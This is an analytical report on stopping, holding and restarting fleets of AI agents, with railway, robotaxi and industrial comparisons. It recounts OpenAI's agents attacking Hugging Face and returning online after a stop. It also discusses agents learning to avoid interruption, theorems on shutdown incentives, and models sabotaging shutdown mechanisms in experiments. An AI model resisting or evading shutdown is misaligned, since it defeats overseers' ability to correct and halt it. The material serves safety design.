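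OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents nine days after the first compromise, and the agents kept running in the meantime. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them turning back to the company's own networks between 13 and 19 July. Hugging Face had protected itself with its own stop, but only OpenAI could end the agents' programs.

The delays at OpenAI came mostly from detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know what a colleague's team had seen in May, much as the driver at Holland Park did not know about the burning smell. The responders dealt with a damaged service and then let the tests resume. The advice of 27 June came two weeks before the first compromise of Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, early signals could have triggered an earlier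 response.

Confirming the shutdown also took a long time. Six days passed between the report that all the workloads had shut down and the discovery of another version of the model, which was receiving little traffic. OpenAI owned the machines and was searching them with outside help. An operator whose agents run on several companies' machines would probably take longer.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who would let the activity continue, but the two steps can take an hour, long enough for the 200-agent server fleet to take 360,000 actions. OpenAI is also working on a way to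 end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, so that a lack of response would again be treated as a sign of danger.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on a different kind of failure.

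### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Most AI systems that cause harm seem to keep running until the harm is done. Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nobody stopped the system. He did not count a company withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as a stop.

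People and institutions carried out most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Technical cut-offs inside the systems accounted for the other 32.

Perez also examined what was missing in the cases where no one stopped the system. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In 506, someone could have stopped the system in practice, but no one had clear legal or institutional authority to do so. In the other 126, the technology to stop it didn't exist. The legal gaps were mainly in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. For physical harms and for agents, the gap was mostly technical, so a fleet operator can't assume that a working switch exists and that only the authority to use it is missing.

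Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the initial coding. Each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers, using instructions that Perez had fixed beforehand. He then resolved their disagreements under a set procedure. The models agreed on how the system had stopped, if it had, in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the second result is 0.32. (This measure tends to be harsh when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.)

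Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 incidents where the models agreed and corrected five. He didn't choose the 24 at random, so five in 24 is only a rough estimate of the error rate.

The finding that most incidents involved no stop looks fairly reliable, at least for this database. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the figure from 80% to 86%. The database may overstate the figure, though, because a fault that an engineer stops within a minute seldom makes the news. The division into legal and technical gaps is less certain, since it depends on whether a stop was feasible, and the models' answers differed most on that question. The final coding contains no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, probably partly because the definition of "possible"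 was broad.

### Would an agent let itself be stopped?

A developer could try to build agents that accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses when an agent would have a reason to allow this. The agent in the game has a plan but is unsure whether it would be good for the human it serves. It can carry out the plan, abandon it, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch the agent off.

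Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- carry out the plan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- abandon it: 0
- let a faultless human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting becomes

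0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This is still better than abandoning the plan as long as the human errs less than about 43% of the time.

An agent that is more confident in its plan has less reason to wait. Suppose it gives the plan a 95% chance of being good. Carrying it out is then worth 8.5, while waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the agent should wait only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time. At 99% confidence, the limit falls to about 2%. An agent that is confidently wrong would therefore have the least reason to wait when someone most needs to stop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on the game, argues for keeping agents uncertain about their objectives. Even that helps only if the agent is trying to achieve what the human wants, because otherwise the human's judgement of the plan is of no use to it.

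In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what agents learn from being interrupted. Suppose one job earns a reward of 10, but an overseer interrupts it half the time, and the agent then gets nothing. Another job earns 6 and is never interrupted. An agent that learns from its average reward will value the first job at 5 and switch to the second, in effect learning to avoid the overseer. Other agents can learn to seek interruptions, if being interrupted brings more reward than the work.

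Some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for example, estimates an action's value as if the agent would always be free to make the best choice next, so an interruption doesn't lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong showed that such methods are "safely interruptible" under certain conditions, and that some others can be modified to qualify. But their result is about what an agent learns from interruptions, so it doesn't cover an agent that already understands the switch and plans around it. Developers often train language-model agents by rewarding whole runs by their results, which is closer to the learner that averages. They could leave interrupted runs out of training, but then the agent would learn nothing from being stopped for good reason.

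The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives reasons to doubt that a designer could make an agent indifferent to being stopped. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), he proves three theorems showing that agents which meet seemingly modest conditions of rationality will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The problem gets worse as agents gain two useful qualities, the ability to tell better options from worse ones and patience about later rewards.

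Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between being stopped now and finishing a job worth 10. If the job's value rises to 11, the agent prefers to finish it and has a reason to protect itself from the stop button. If the value falls to 9, it prefers to be stopped. Part of the difficulty is that the agent is indifferent at only one value, and no designer can keep every job at that value.

Thornley suggests building agents that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. This differs from indifference because slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. Perez describes two other replies. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that ordinary utilities can't make disobeying a stop command always wrong, since the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. They propose that the agent put obedience first and compare task rewards only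 among options that obey. Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent can't achieve this and settles for its assigned work, while one strong enough to escape its controls would switch itself off. However, an agent with this goal might misbehave to make someone stop it.

All these proposals require a developer to give an agent precise preferences, and nobody can yet do that reliably with a language model. In artificial experiments, some frontier models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after being explicitly told to allow shutdown.

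A stop should therefore work without the agent's cooperation. Perez points out that a language model only produces text. A separate, conventional program turns that text into an email or a database command, and an operator can halt that program by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Training agents to accept a stop is still worthwhile, since a cooperative agent can halt more tidily.

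An external stop can also fail if agents gain control of the systems that enforce it. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet the next day. At the server company, the stop button should run on a computer that no agent can reach and act directly on the gate and the cloud account. The engineer should test it regularly on running agents, including some told to keep working.

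## The state a stopped fleet is left in, and how it restarts

When an engineer stops 200 agents, some will be idle and others will be in the middle of a job. A stopped agent is in a safe state only if it does no harm and leaves no dangerous work half done. Whether a fleet reaches that state depends on how its agents stop and what keeps them stopped.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists them under the standard's European number. Each category has a rough counterpart for agents.

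| Category | Machine | Fleet of agents | Main danger for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End every agent's program and revoke its credentials | Half-finished work |
| 1 | Brake under power, then cut it | Give each agent 30 seconds to finish or undo its current step, then do the same | Agents can still act for 30 seconds |
| 2 | Brake and leave the power on | Refuse new leases but leave the programs running | Agents can resume if the hold fails |

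According to an equipment manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 suits a planned pause. The EU's Machinery Regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on, provided the stop is monitored and maintained.

For agents, the choice depends largely on how much the engineer trusts them. An agent working from an outdated record can probably use its 30 seconds well, but agents attacking another company's systems should get none. If agents get the time, the gate can reduce the risk by allowing only actions that finish or undo a job it has already approved.

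### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a freight train for the night at Nantes, Quebec. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil and stood on a slope just over seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the night from the locomotive's recorder and brake tests.

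Two kinds of brake could hold the train. A hand brake is mechanical and stays on until someone releases it. The locomotives' air brakes need compressed air, which leaks, so an engine has to keep running to replace it. The engineer set seven hand brakes, left the first locomotive running and shut down the other four.

The company's instructions called for at least nine hand brakes and a test to prove that they could hold the train by themselves. The engineer did this test with the locomotives' air brakes still on. The train didn't move, so it seemed secure. It needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay where it was:

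| Situation | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's test | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
| A correct test | 48,600 | 0 | 48,600 |
| The moment the train rolled | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |

The running locomotive was smoking heavily, but the engineer and a traffic controller agreed to leave it until morning. It caught fire soon after the engineer left. Firefighters cut off its fuel, which stopped the engine at 11:58 p.m., and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a controller, and then everyone left without starting another locomotive.

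The air pressure then fell by about one pound per square inch a minute. Every car also had automatic brakes that apply when the pressure drops, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) explains that this leak was too slow to trigger them. An hour after the engine stopped, the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of town at about 1:15 a.m., and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

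The locomotives broke away and came to rest on an uphill slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, some of them rolled back towards the centre and hit the others.

The firefighters were right to stop the engine, but the engine had been keeping the train in place. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes. In the board's trials, setting 18 took only eight minutes longer than setting seven. The board also called for physical defences against runaways. The siding next to the train had a device to derail any stray car before it reached the main track, but there was none between the train and the town.

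### What holds a stopped fleet

A stopped fleet also needs the equivalent of a hand brake, which keeps the agents halted even if every program around them fails. Suppose the coordinator holds the 200 agents by replying "wait" whenever one requests work. If it crashes and restarts with no record of the stop, it will start assigning jobs again. Revoking the agents' credentials works better because they stay revoked until someone issues new ones.

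Unlike a lease, a stop should not expire by itself. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop command to stay in force until someone deliberately releases the stop device. It also requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when power returns after a cut.

The engineer can test the hold by switching off the coordinator and the monitors while the fleet is stopped, then checking that the gate still refuses every request. She then restarts the gate itself and checks again. Any server that is holding a stop in place should carry a clear warning, so that a colleague dealing with some other fault doesn't switch it off.

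### When stopping is the hazard

A robotaxi that stops under uncertainty may inconvenience a few drivers, but hundreds stopping at once can block a city's ambulances.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from the company that their choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and their requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in the road.

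The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) described the consequences in a filing to the state regulator. According to Waymo's figures, its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, leaving up to 64 that someone had to retrieve. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another. The city's emergency dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

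Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension meant refusing new passengers, which did not free the cars that were already stuck. Some cars were blocking each other, and clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon (Fortune, 2025).

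Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, described by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the company also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with urgent problems first. It declined to say how many remote workers it has per car. The update should reduce stalling, but cars will also cross more often without checking with a remote worker. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

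Baidu's Apollo Go cars stalled across Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) put the number at 100 or more. Some stopped in fast lanes or on elevated roads. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) says passengers waited up to nearly two hours while the cars' emergency buttons failed and the customer hotlines were busy. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos showing that other vehicles had hit some of the cars.

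The cause in Wuhan is much less clear. Police blamed a "system failure", and customer service staff mentioned network problems. Unnamed industry insiders cited by EVMagz suggested that a built-in safety response stopped the cars. That would fit a lost connection, but the evidence is thin. The authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan while they investigated and stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Some cities have since resumed issuing them, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

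Under the earlier rule, holding an agent back is better whenever the chance of an accident exceeds D/H, the harm from delay divided by the harm from an accident. Both cases complicate this rule because D grows as more agents stop. If an accident is 1,000 times as harmful as one stalled car, a car should wait whenever continuing carries more than a 0.1% chance of an accident. If the streets are already so full that one more stalled car does 50 times the usual harm, the threshold rises to 5%.

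A single car can't detect how many others have stopped, so a monitor has to count them and change the default for the whole fleet. A car that loses its connection could also drive slowly to the nearest place it can pull over, much as a London Underground train continues to the next station after an alarm in a tunnel.

### What a clean stop has to close

A halted software agent doesn't block a road, but the tasks and instructions it leaves behind can still take effect. A clean stop, as Perez argues, has to close each of them in turn. For the server fleet, that means at least five kinds of loose end:

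| Left behind | What can go wrong | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Open transactions (groups of database changes that take effect together or not at all) | They keep records locked, so other programs wait | Have the database cancel them, then confirm that it has |
| Queued jobs | They run later without the agent | Freeze the queue, then review each job |
| Messages already sent | The recipient acts on them | Send a cancellation and check whether anyone has acted |
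| Delegated subtasks | Other agents keep working for one that has stopped | Trace every subtask from its parent and stop it too |
| Credentials | Copies and open sessions still work | Revoke the keys and end the sessions |

A subtask whose parent has stopped is an orphan. It may carry on with nobody to receive its result or notice if it goes wrong. The gate can prevent this by tying each subtask's lease to its parent's, so that revoking the parent's lease also revokes the subtask's. This works only inside the company, so if an agent has handed work to another company's agent, the engineer has to contact that company.

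If the engineer stops the agents before the coordinator, the coordinator may treat their jobs as failed and assign them to new agents. She should first stop the coordinator from assigning work, then freeze the queues, and then halt the agents. She also needs access to the affected systems to clean up, so she should have a separate recovery account that no agent can use. Otherwise, revoking the agents' credentials could lock her out too, or she might have to give access back to the agents she has just stopped.

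### A half-finished migration

Suppose agent 88 is moving the company's order database from server A to server B one night. Fifty programs use the database, and each records an order about every ten minutes. The agent has a five-step plan:

1. Copy the data to B while A stays in use.
2. Make A read-only and copy the latest changes.
3. Check that the two copies match.
4. Switch the programs to B one at a time, at 20 seconds each.
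5. Delete the data on A.

The engineer stops the fleet ten minutes into step 4 because other agents seem to be deleting backups. Thirty programs now use B, which holds about 15 new orders that A doesn't have. The other 20 programs still point to A and can't record orders. If she investigates for an hour before changing anything, the company will refuse about 120 orders.

**Completion** means switching the remaining 20 programs to B. It takes just under seven minutes, during which the company refuses about seven orders.

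Rollback means making B read-only, copying its 15 new orders back to A, letting A accept orders again and returning the 30 programs to A. The switching alone takes ten minutes and loses about 16 orders.

Completion is quicker, but it relies on B being sound. If the engineer suspects agent 88 or finds a fault on B, she should roll back and check the 15 orders by hand. If the stop had come during step 2, rollback would have been easy, because A would still have had every order and she could have let it accept new ones. After step 5, rollback would be impossible without a backup, and the other agents may have been deleting backups. The company should therefore put off step 5 for a few days, even though it must pay for two servers in the meantime.

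Either way, the engineer needs to know exactly how far the agent got. The gate could block a migration until the agent has filed a plan that includes a way to undo each step. It could then log each step as it finishes. An ordinary program using the recovery account could then complete the migration or roll it back while agent 88 stays off.

### Returning to service

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what a careful restart involves. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the aircraft from flying on 13 March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, so the grounding resembled a category 1 stop.

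In Perez's account of the return to service, investigators first traced the problem to the design of MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down, and to its interaction with a sensor and the pilots. Boeing then changed the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators reviewed the result. The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, 20 months after imposing it, but no aircraft could fly until it had received the required corrections.

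The FAA's order made the return depend on whether the danger had gone. It set no date and didn't require the accident investigation to be finished first. OpenAI did much less before it resumed its tests in July 2026, and its agents were soon back online.

A long stop can itself cause harm. After the US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though other causes may have contributed. Some faults don't justify a stop. Tesla, for example, corrected a driver-assistance feature on about two million cars with a software update while the cars stayed on the road.

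For the server fleet, the sequence could look like this:

1. **Find the cause.** The engineer works out why the agents deleted backups and whether other agents have the same fault.
2. **Fix it.** She corrects the faulty instruction and adds a rule to the gate.
3. **Check the fix.** Someone else recreates the original conditions on test servers, first without the fix, to confirm that the deletions happen, and then with it.
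4. **Return in stages.** Two agents restart for an hour, then 20, then all 200.

Restarting in stages limits the damage from a bad fix, but it is weak evidence that a fix works. Two agents take 3,600 actions in an hour. If none of these does harm, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/3,600, or one in 1,200. After a clean hour with 20 agents, the limit falls to one in 12,000. At that rate, the full fleet would still do harm 30 times an hour. (The calculation also assumes that she would notice any harm and that the early jobs resemble the later ones.) This is why the third step matters so much. As an AI example of a staged return after a fix, Perez cites the return of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

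The fleet will also have a backlog, and if all the agents try to catch up at once, they could overload the servers they maintain. Many of their plans will be out of date, so every agent should request a new lease and reread the current state before it acts. Agents whose unfinished work is blocking others should go first. The engineer should check that the gate's rules and records survived the stop, since a control computer can restart without its safety data.

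### Who should hold the power to restart

Many people should be able to stop a fleet, but very few should be able to restart it. Whoever sees the danger first may have only seconds to act, so suspicion can be enough to justify a stop. A restart needs evidence about the cause, the fix and the state of every unfinished job, which the person who pressed the button may not have. There is usually time to gather that evidence if the fleet is in a safe state.

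The people under most pressure to restart are often those who lose money while the fleet is idle. Boeing and the airlines had strong reasons to get the 737 MAX flying, but the FAA decided when to lift the US ban. At the server company, whoever wrote the fix or is responsible for clearing the backlog should not approve a full restart. The coordinator shouldn't approve it either, because it may share the fault that caused the stop.

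Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. It only makes restarting possible, and restarting normally takes a second deliberate act. As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. A fleet could likewise restart by itself after a brief network fault that its monitors have fully diagnosed, but not after a stop that a person ordered.

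The regulation also requires lockable power isolators wherever reconnection could endanger someone. A fleet can copy this by recording each stop separately. If the engineer stops the agents over the deleted backups and a colleague stops them an hour later over a security alert, resolving the first problem should lift only the first stop. The fleet stays halted until the colleague, or a named replacement, lifts the second.

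## What happens when people override a refusal

When a permission gate blocks an action, the overseer has to work out whether the action is dangerous or the gate is wrong. Fail-safe design makes this harder, because a signal held at red by a broken wire can look the same from the signal box as one protecting a train. If faults are common, a signaller who blames the equipment will usually be right, but in each of the collisions described here, the signaller blamed equipment that was working.

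### The Sykes release key

By the 1890s, some busy British lines used "lock and block" apparatus, invented by William Sykes. Once a signaller had accepted a train into a section of line, the apparatus locked so that he couldn't accept another. As the train left the section, its wheels pressed a treadle beside the rail, which released the lock.

A broken treadle left the lock on. This was a right-side (safe) failure, but it closed the line, so signallers had a key to release the lock by hand. They could use it without proving that the treadle had failed.

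On the morning of 21 March 1898, a train from Tonbridge was standing in thick fog at a red signal just outside St Johns station in south-east London. The signaller, William Honey, had lost track of it and believed it had already passed. When the next signal box offered him a train from Hastings, he found the apparatus locked. Some treadles in the area were unreliable, and signallers were used to occasionally needing a key to release the lock. Honey assumed a treadle had failed again and used his key. The Hastings train ran into the back of the Tonbridge train at about 8 mph, killing three people and injuring about 20.

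Two people questioned Honey. Stephen Clews, the lad who kept the register of trains, saw him accept the Hastings train and asked whether the Tonbridge train had passed. Honey said it had. The station master heard an engine letting off steam in the fog and came to ask whether Honey knew a train was waiting. Honey did know, but he thought it was the Hastings train. The station master then walked along the platform to the engine, where the guard told him about the collision.

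The station master probably came too late, but Clews asked just as Honey was accepting the train. Clews's question didn't help because Honey answered from memory and remembered wrongly. Looking for the Tonbridge train in the register, or sending someone to look at the signal, would have been a real check.

The official inquiry found hardly any excuse for Honey, who admitted his mistake. That seems a little harsh, because using the key had been the right thing to do whenever a treadle really had failed, so his work on the railway had repeatedly trained him to distrust the lock.

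### Three more collisions

At Battersea Park in London on 2 April 1937, G. F. Childs was working the signal box unsupervised for the first time, with ten trains due in seven minutes. He tried to clear a signal before setting the points, and the apparatus locked, as it should have. To release it, Childs and the signaller at the next box had to press buttons at the same time. Childs pressed the wrong button, and when nothing happened, he decided the apparatus had failed. He opened its case to reset it by hand and accidentally freed the lock protecting another train. He then accepted a third train into the same section, and ten people died.

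Childs had made a similar mistake two hours earlier, when he worked two signals in the wrong order and blamed the resulting lock-up on a treadle. A rule allowed signallers to open the case in an emergency. The inquiry recommended deleting that rule so that only qualified technicians would do such work. It also recommended replacing the old apparatus with track circuits sooner.

Signallers on other parts of the line still had their keys. In October 1947, an inexperienced signaller near South Croydon forgot about a train that was standing in fog. He thought the lock was a fault in the old equipment and used his key to override it, and 32 people died. At Barnes in December 1955, a signaller forgot about a freight train and used his key to clear the signals for a passenger train. Thirteen people died, most of them because of a fire that started when wreckage short-circuited the electric rail.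 The official report also found that the circuit breakers were too slow to cut the current.

The signaller at the box before Barnes had also made a mistake by offering the passenger train without waiting for a message that the freight train had left the section. The lock was therefore the only remaining protection when the Barnes signaller released it.

### Bad Aibling

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling in Bavaria. Eleven people died in the collision, and one of the injured died two months later. The official account is the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling–Kolbermoor*. (The Bundesstelle, or BEU, is Germany's rail accident investigation authority.)

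The line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor has a single track, and the trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor station. One signaller, based at Bad Aibling, controlled both stations.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 06:38:35 | The signaller sets a route out of Kolbermoor for the westbound train |
| From about 06:39 | He tries to clear the signal at Bad Aibling for the eastbound train, but it stays red |
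| 06:40:47 | The westbound train stops at Kolbermoor |
| 06:43:38 | The eastbound train leaves Bad Aibling on a substitute signal |
| 06:45:02 | The westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on a green signal |
| 06:45:41 | The eastbound train leaves an intermediate stop, also on a substitute signal |
| 06:46:20 | The signaller makes his first emergency call |
| 06:46:56 | The trains collide |

The signaller first thought the trains would pass at Bad Aibling, so he gave the westbound train a green signal to leave Kolbermoor. He soon realised they were due to pass at Kolbermoor, but he had forgotten about the green signal. The interlocking then refused to clear the line for the eastbound train, because the westbound train already had permission to use it.

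He concluded that the equipment was faulty and tried to release it with an auxiliary button. This had no effect because he combined the auxiliary button with the one for the eastbound signal. If he had chosen the westbound one, the signal at Kolbermoor would have turned red. He then used the substitute signal, Zs 1, which authorises a driver to pass a red signal at close to normal speed. The eastbound train needed it twice, once to leave Bad Aibling and once at a signal further along the line.

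When the eastbound train left Bad Aibling, the track ahead was still empty. The danger came from another train that had permission to move but hadn't started. German rules required the signaller to confirm that the last train had cleared the line, but they were worded for trains that had already run. He checked the track indicators instead, which the rules did not allow in that situation, and the indicators gave him incomplete information.

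An engineer overseeing software agents could make the same mistake. If agent 17 has a lease on a database but hasn't sent its first command, the database will look idle. The engineer has to check the active leases as well as the state of the database before she releases agent 142.

### What the signaller could see

The control panel made the mistake easier to make. On the neighbouring stretch of line, a yellow strip lit up along the track whenever a train had permission to use it, but between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor the strip stayed dark. Two small indicators showed that the signals along the line were locked, but they always lit up together, so the signaller couldn't tell from them which way a train was coming.

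The green signal at Kolbermoor appeared at the top right of the panel, while the buttons for the eastbound train's signals were in the middle on the left. A 1984 directive called for direction controls and indicators on lines of this kind, but it required them in existing installations only as far as funds allowed, and this line never got them. The BEU considers that they would have helped prevent the accident.

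When the signaller realised his mistake, he made an emergency call. His phone offered two kinds. One went to train drivers, and the other, labelled as the emergency call for the line, went to track workers and neighbouring signallers. He chose the second kind twice, once before the collision and once after it.

The first call began 36 seconds before the collision. Each train could stop from 100 km/h in about 300 metres, a distance it would cover in roughly 11 seconds at that speed. Even allowing for the time needed to give the order, the drivers probably had enough time to stop. The investigators concluded that a call to the drivers could have prevented the collision. The signaller had practised that call five months earlier, but his training covered the other call only in theory, and he had never had to make a real one. The BEU recommended combining the two calls into one button.

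Signallers at Bad Aibling had used the substitute signal 12 times in about three months, whereas the key at St Johns was part of the daily routine. Two of those 12 uses were for the accident train, and the investigators found a plausible reason for the other ten. Habit therefore doesn't explain every bad override. Someone who rarely uses an override may not know how to check that it is safe.

### The phone and the panel

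The signaller had broken the rules by playing an online game on his phone for more than 21 of the 31 minutes before 06:40:47. He then stopped, before giving the substitute signals, but an expert at his criminal trial thought the game had probably still reduced his attention.

Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, accepts that the game on the dispatcher's phone distracted him but calls the trial's focus on it one-sided. Expert witnesses had explained why none of the safeguards corrected his mistake, but the court gave this little weight. The explanation given by the BEU, the German rail accident investigation agency, includes the incomplete panel, rules scattered over several documents, wrong local instructions and the confusing emergency buttons. Its investigators could not say whether he would have forgotten the green signal without the phone.

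Pachl isn't independent of the investigators, since his institute at the Technical University of Braunschweig wrote the human-factors analysis for their report. But the older accidents support his view. The signallers at St Johns and South Croydon had no smartphones when they lost track of trains. A phone ban may remove one reason signallers forget trains, but a good panel can help regardless of why they forget.

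### A section reset by mistake

The collision between Altheim and Dieburg in Hesse on 19 May 2022 began with a software error and involved three freight trains. The BEU's *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023) describes how a signaller came to declare a section empty while a train was standing in it.

Signallers follow trains on a screen that labels each one with its number. This screen is not part of the safety equipment. At 02:52, a signaller in Babenhausen cancelled a route for train B, and the software wrote B's number over train A's. He moved B's number back to the right place but forgot to restore A's, so A continued without a label.

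At 03:11, the signaller in Dieburg saw an occupied section with no train number. Axle counters detect trains on this line by counting wheels in and out of each section. He assumed one of them had miscounted, but train A was in the section.

Under the rules, the signaller should have told B's driver to go slowly through the section, then stopped the train at the signal outside Dieburg and confirmed which train it was. Once he had seen the end of B pass, he would have known that the section was empty. But he cleared the signal too early, and A, which was waiting there unnoticed, came through instead. He took A for B, checked its end and reset the axle counter at 03:34. The section now counted as empty, although B was still in it. Half an hour later, C entered on a green signal and ran into B, killing C's driver.

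The signaller had several warnings. The train he was watching moved too fast for one that was supposed to be going slowly. A timeout message also indicated a real train, but such messages were frequent and he may have ignored it out of habit. He rightly called B's driver, who repeatedly gave the correct location, but he still trusted his screen and tried to persuade the driver that the train was somewhere else.

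Train A's driver could have helped too. He had waited about 21 minutes at the signal without calling to ask why, although under the rules he should have called within five.

### Presuming that a refusal is correct

At St Johns, South Croydon, Barnes and Bad Aibling, the signaller had forgotten a train, or a permission he had given it, and the equipment was still protecting the train. Childs had triggered the lock himself by working in the wrong order. At Dieburg, bad data hid the train. In most of these cases, the signaller was tempted to conclude that the equipment was faulty because that fitted what he already believed about the line, while the correct explanation required him to doubt that belief.

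Swiss railways have a rule for when a signal won't clear, which Pachl quotes in full. The signaller must presume that someone has left out a step or that there is an operational reason, such as another train. He may treat the refusal as a fault only after ruling out both. Germany's rail network operator adopted the same wording in summer 2018.

A writer in a German railway magazine objected that asking why a signal won't clear is just common sense. Pachl replies that signallers do ask, but often struggle to find the right answer. He cites two incidents in 2017, at Gruiten and near Meerbusch, in which the decisive mistake came at this point. He also says the general rule needs practical aids for finding the cause.

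The rule would have given each signaller something to look for. Honey would have had to find the Tonbridge train, and Childs would have checked his points. The signaller at Bad Aibling would have looked for a train with permission to come the other way, and that search would have led directly to the green signal at Kolbermoor.

But the rule hasn't ended such mistakes. The Dieburg collision happened four years after Germany adopted it. In February 2024, a signaller at Bruchköbel used the substitute signal to send a high-speed train into a section where a freight train was standing. According to the BEU's *Trouble due to operational error Bruchköbel station* (2025), he had asked his colleague at Nidderau whether the freight train had arrived, and the colleague wrongly said it had.

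At Nidderau, a real fault in a different section turned two signals red, which caused the software to move the freight train's number into the station. The colleague trusted the number without seeing the train. He noticed his mistake in time and sent an emergency stop order. The high-speed train was also under orders to drive slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction, a precaution Germany had introduced because of Bad Aibling.

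Asking a second person therefore helps only if that person has better evidence. The colleague at Nidderau was passing on what he had read on an unreliable screen. After Dieburg, the BEU concluded that nobody should override safety equipment solely because of a display that is less reliable than the equipment. If a driver's account of where a train is contradicts the screen, the BEU advises bringing in another decision-maker and not continuing until the contradiction is resolved.

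### The odds of an unchecked override

Suppose 5% of refusals are genuine and the rest are false alarms. An overseer who overrides one without checking has a 95% chance of being right. If she does this n times, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the refusals was genuine is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Unchecked overrides | Chance that at least one refusal was genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
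| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 60 | 95% |

After 14 overrides, there is about an even chance that she has overridden a real warning. She may not know it, because many dangerous overrides do no harm. For example, a train let into an occupied section may stop in time. Her experience will then make refusals seem even less reliable than they are.

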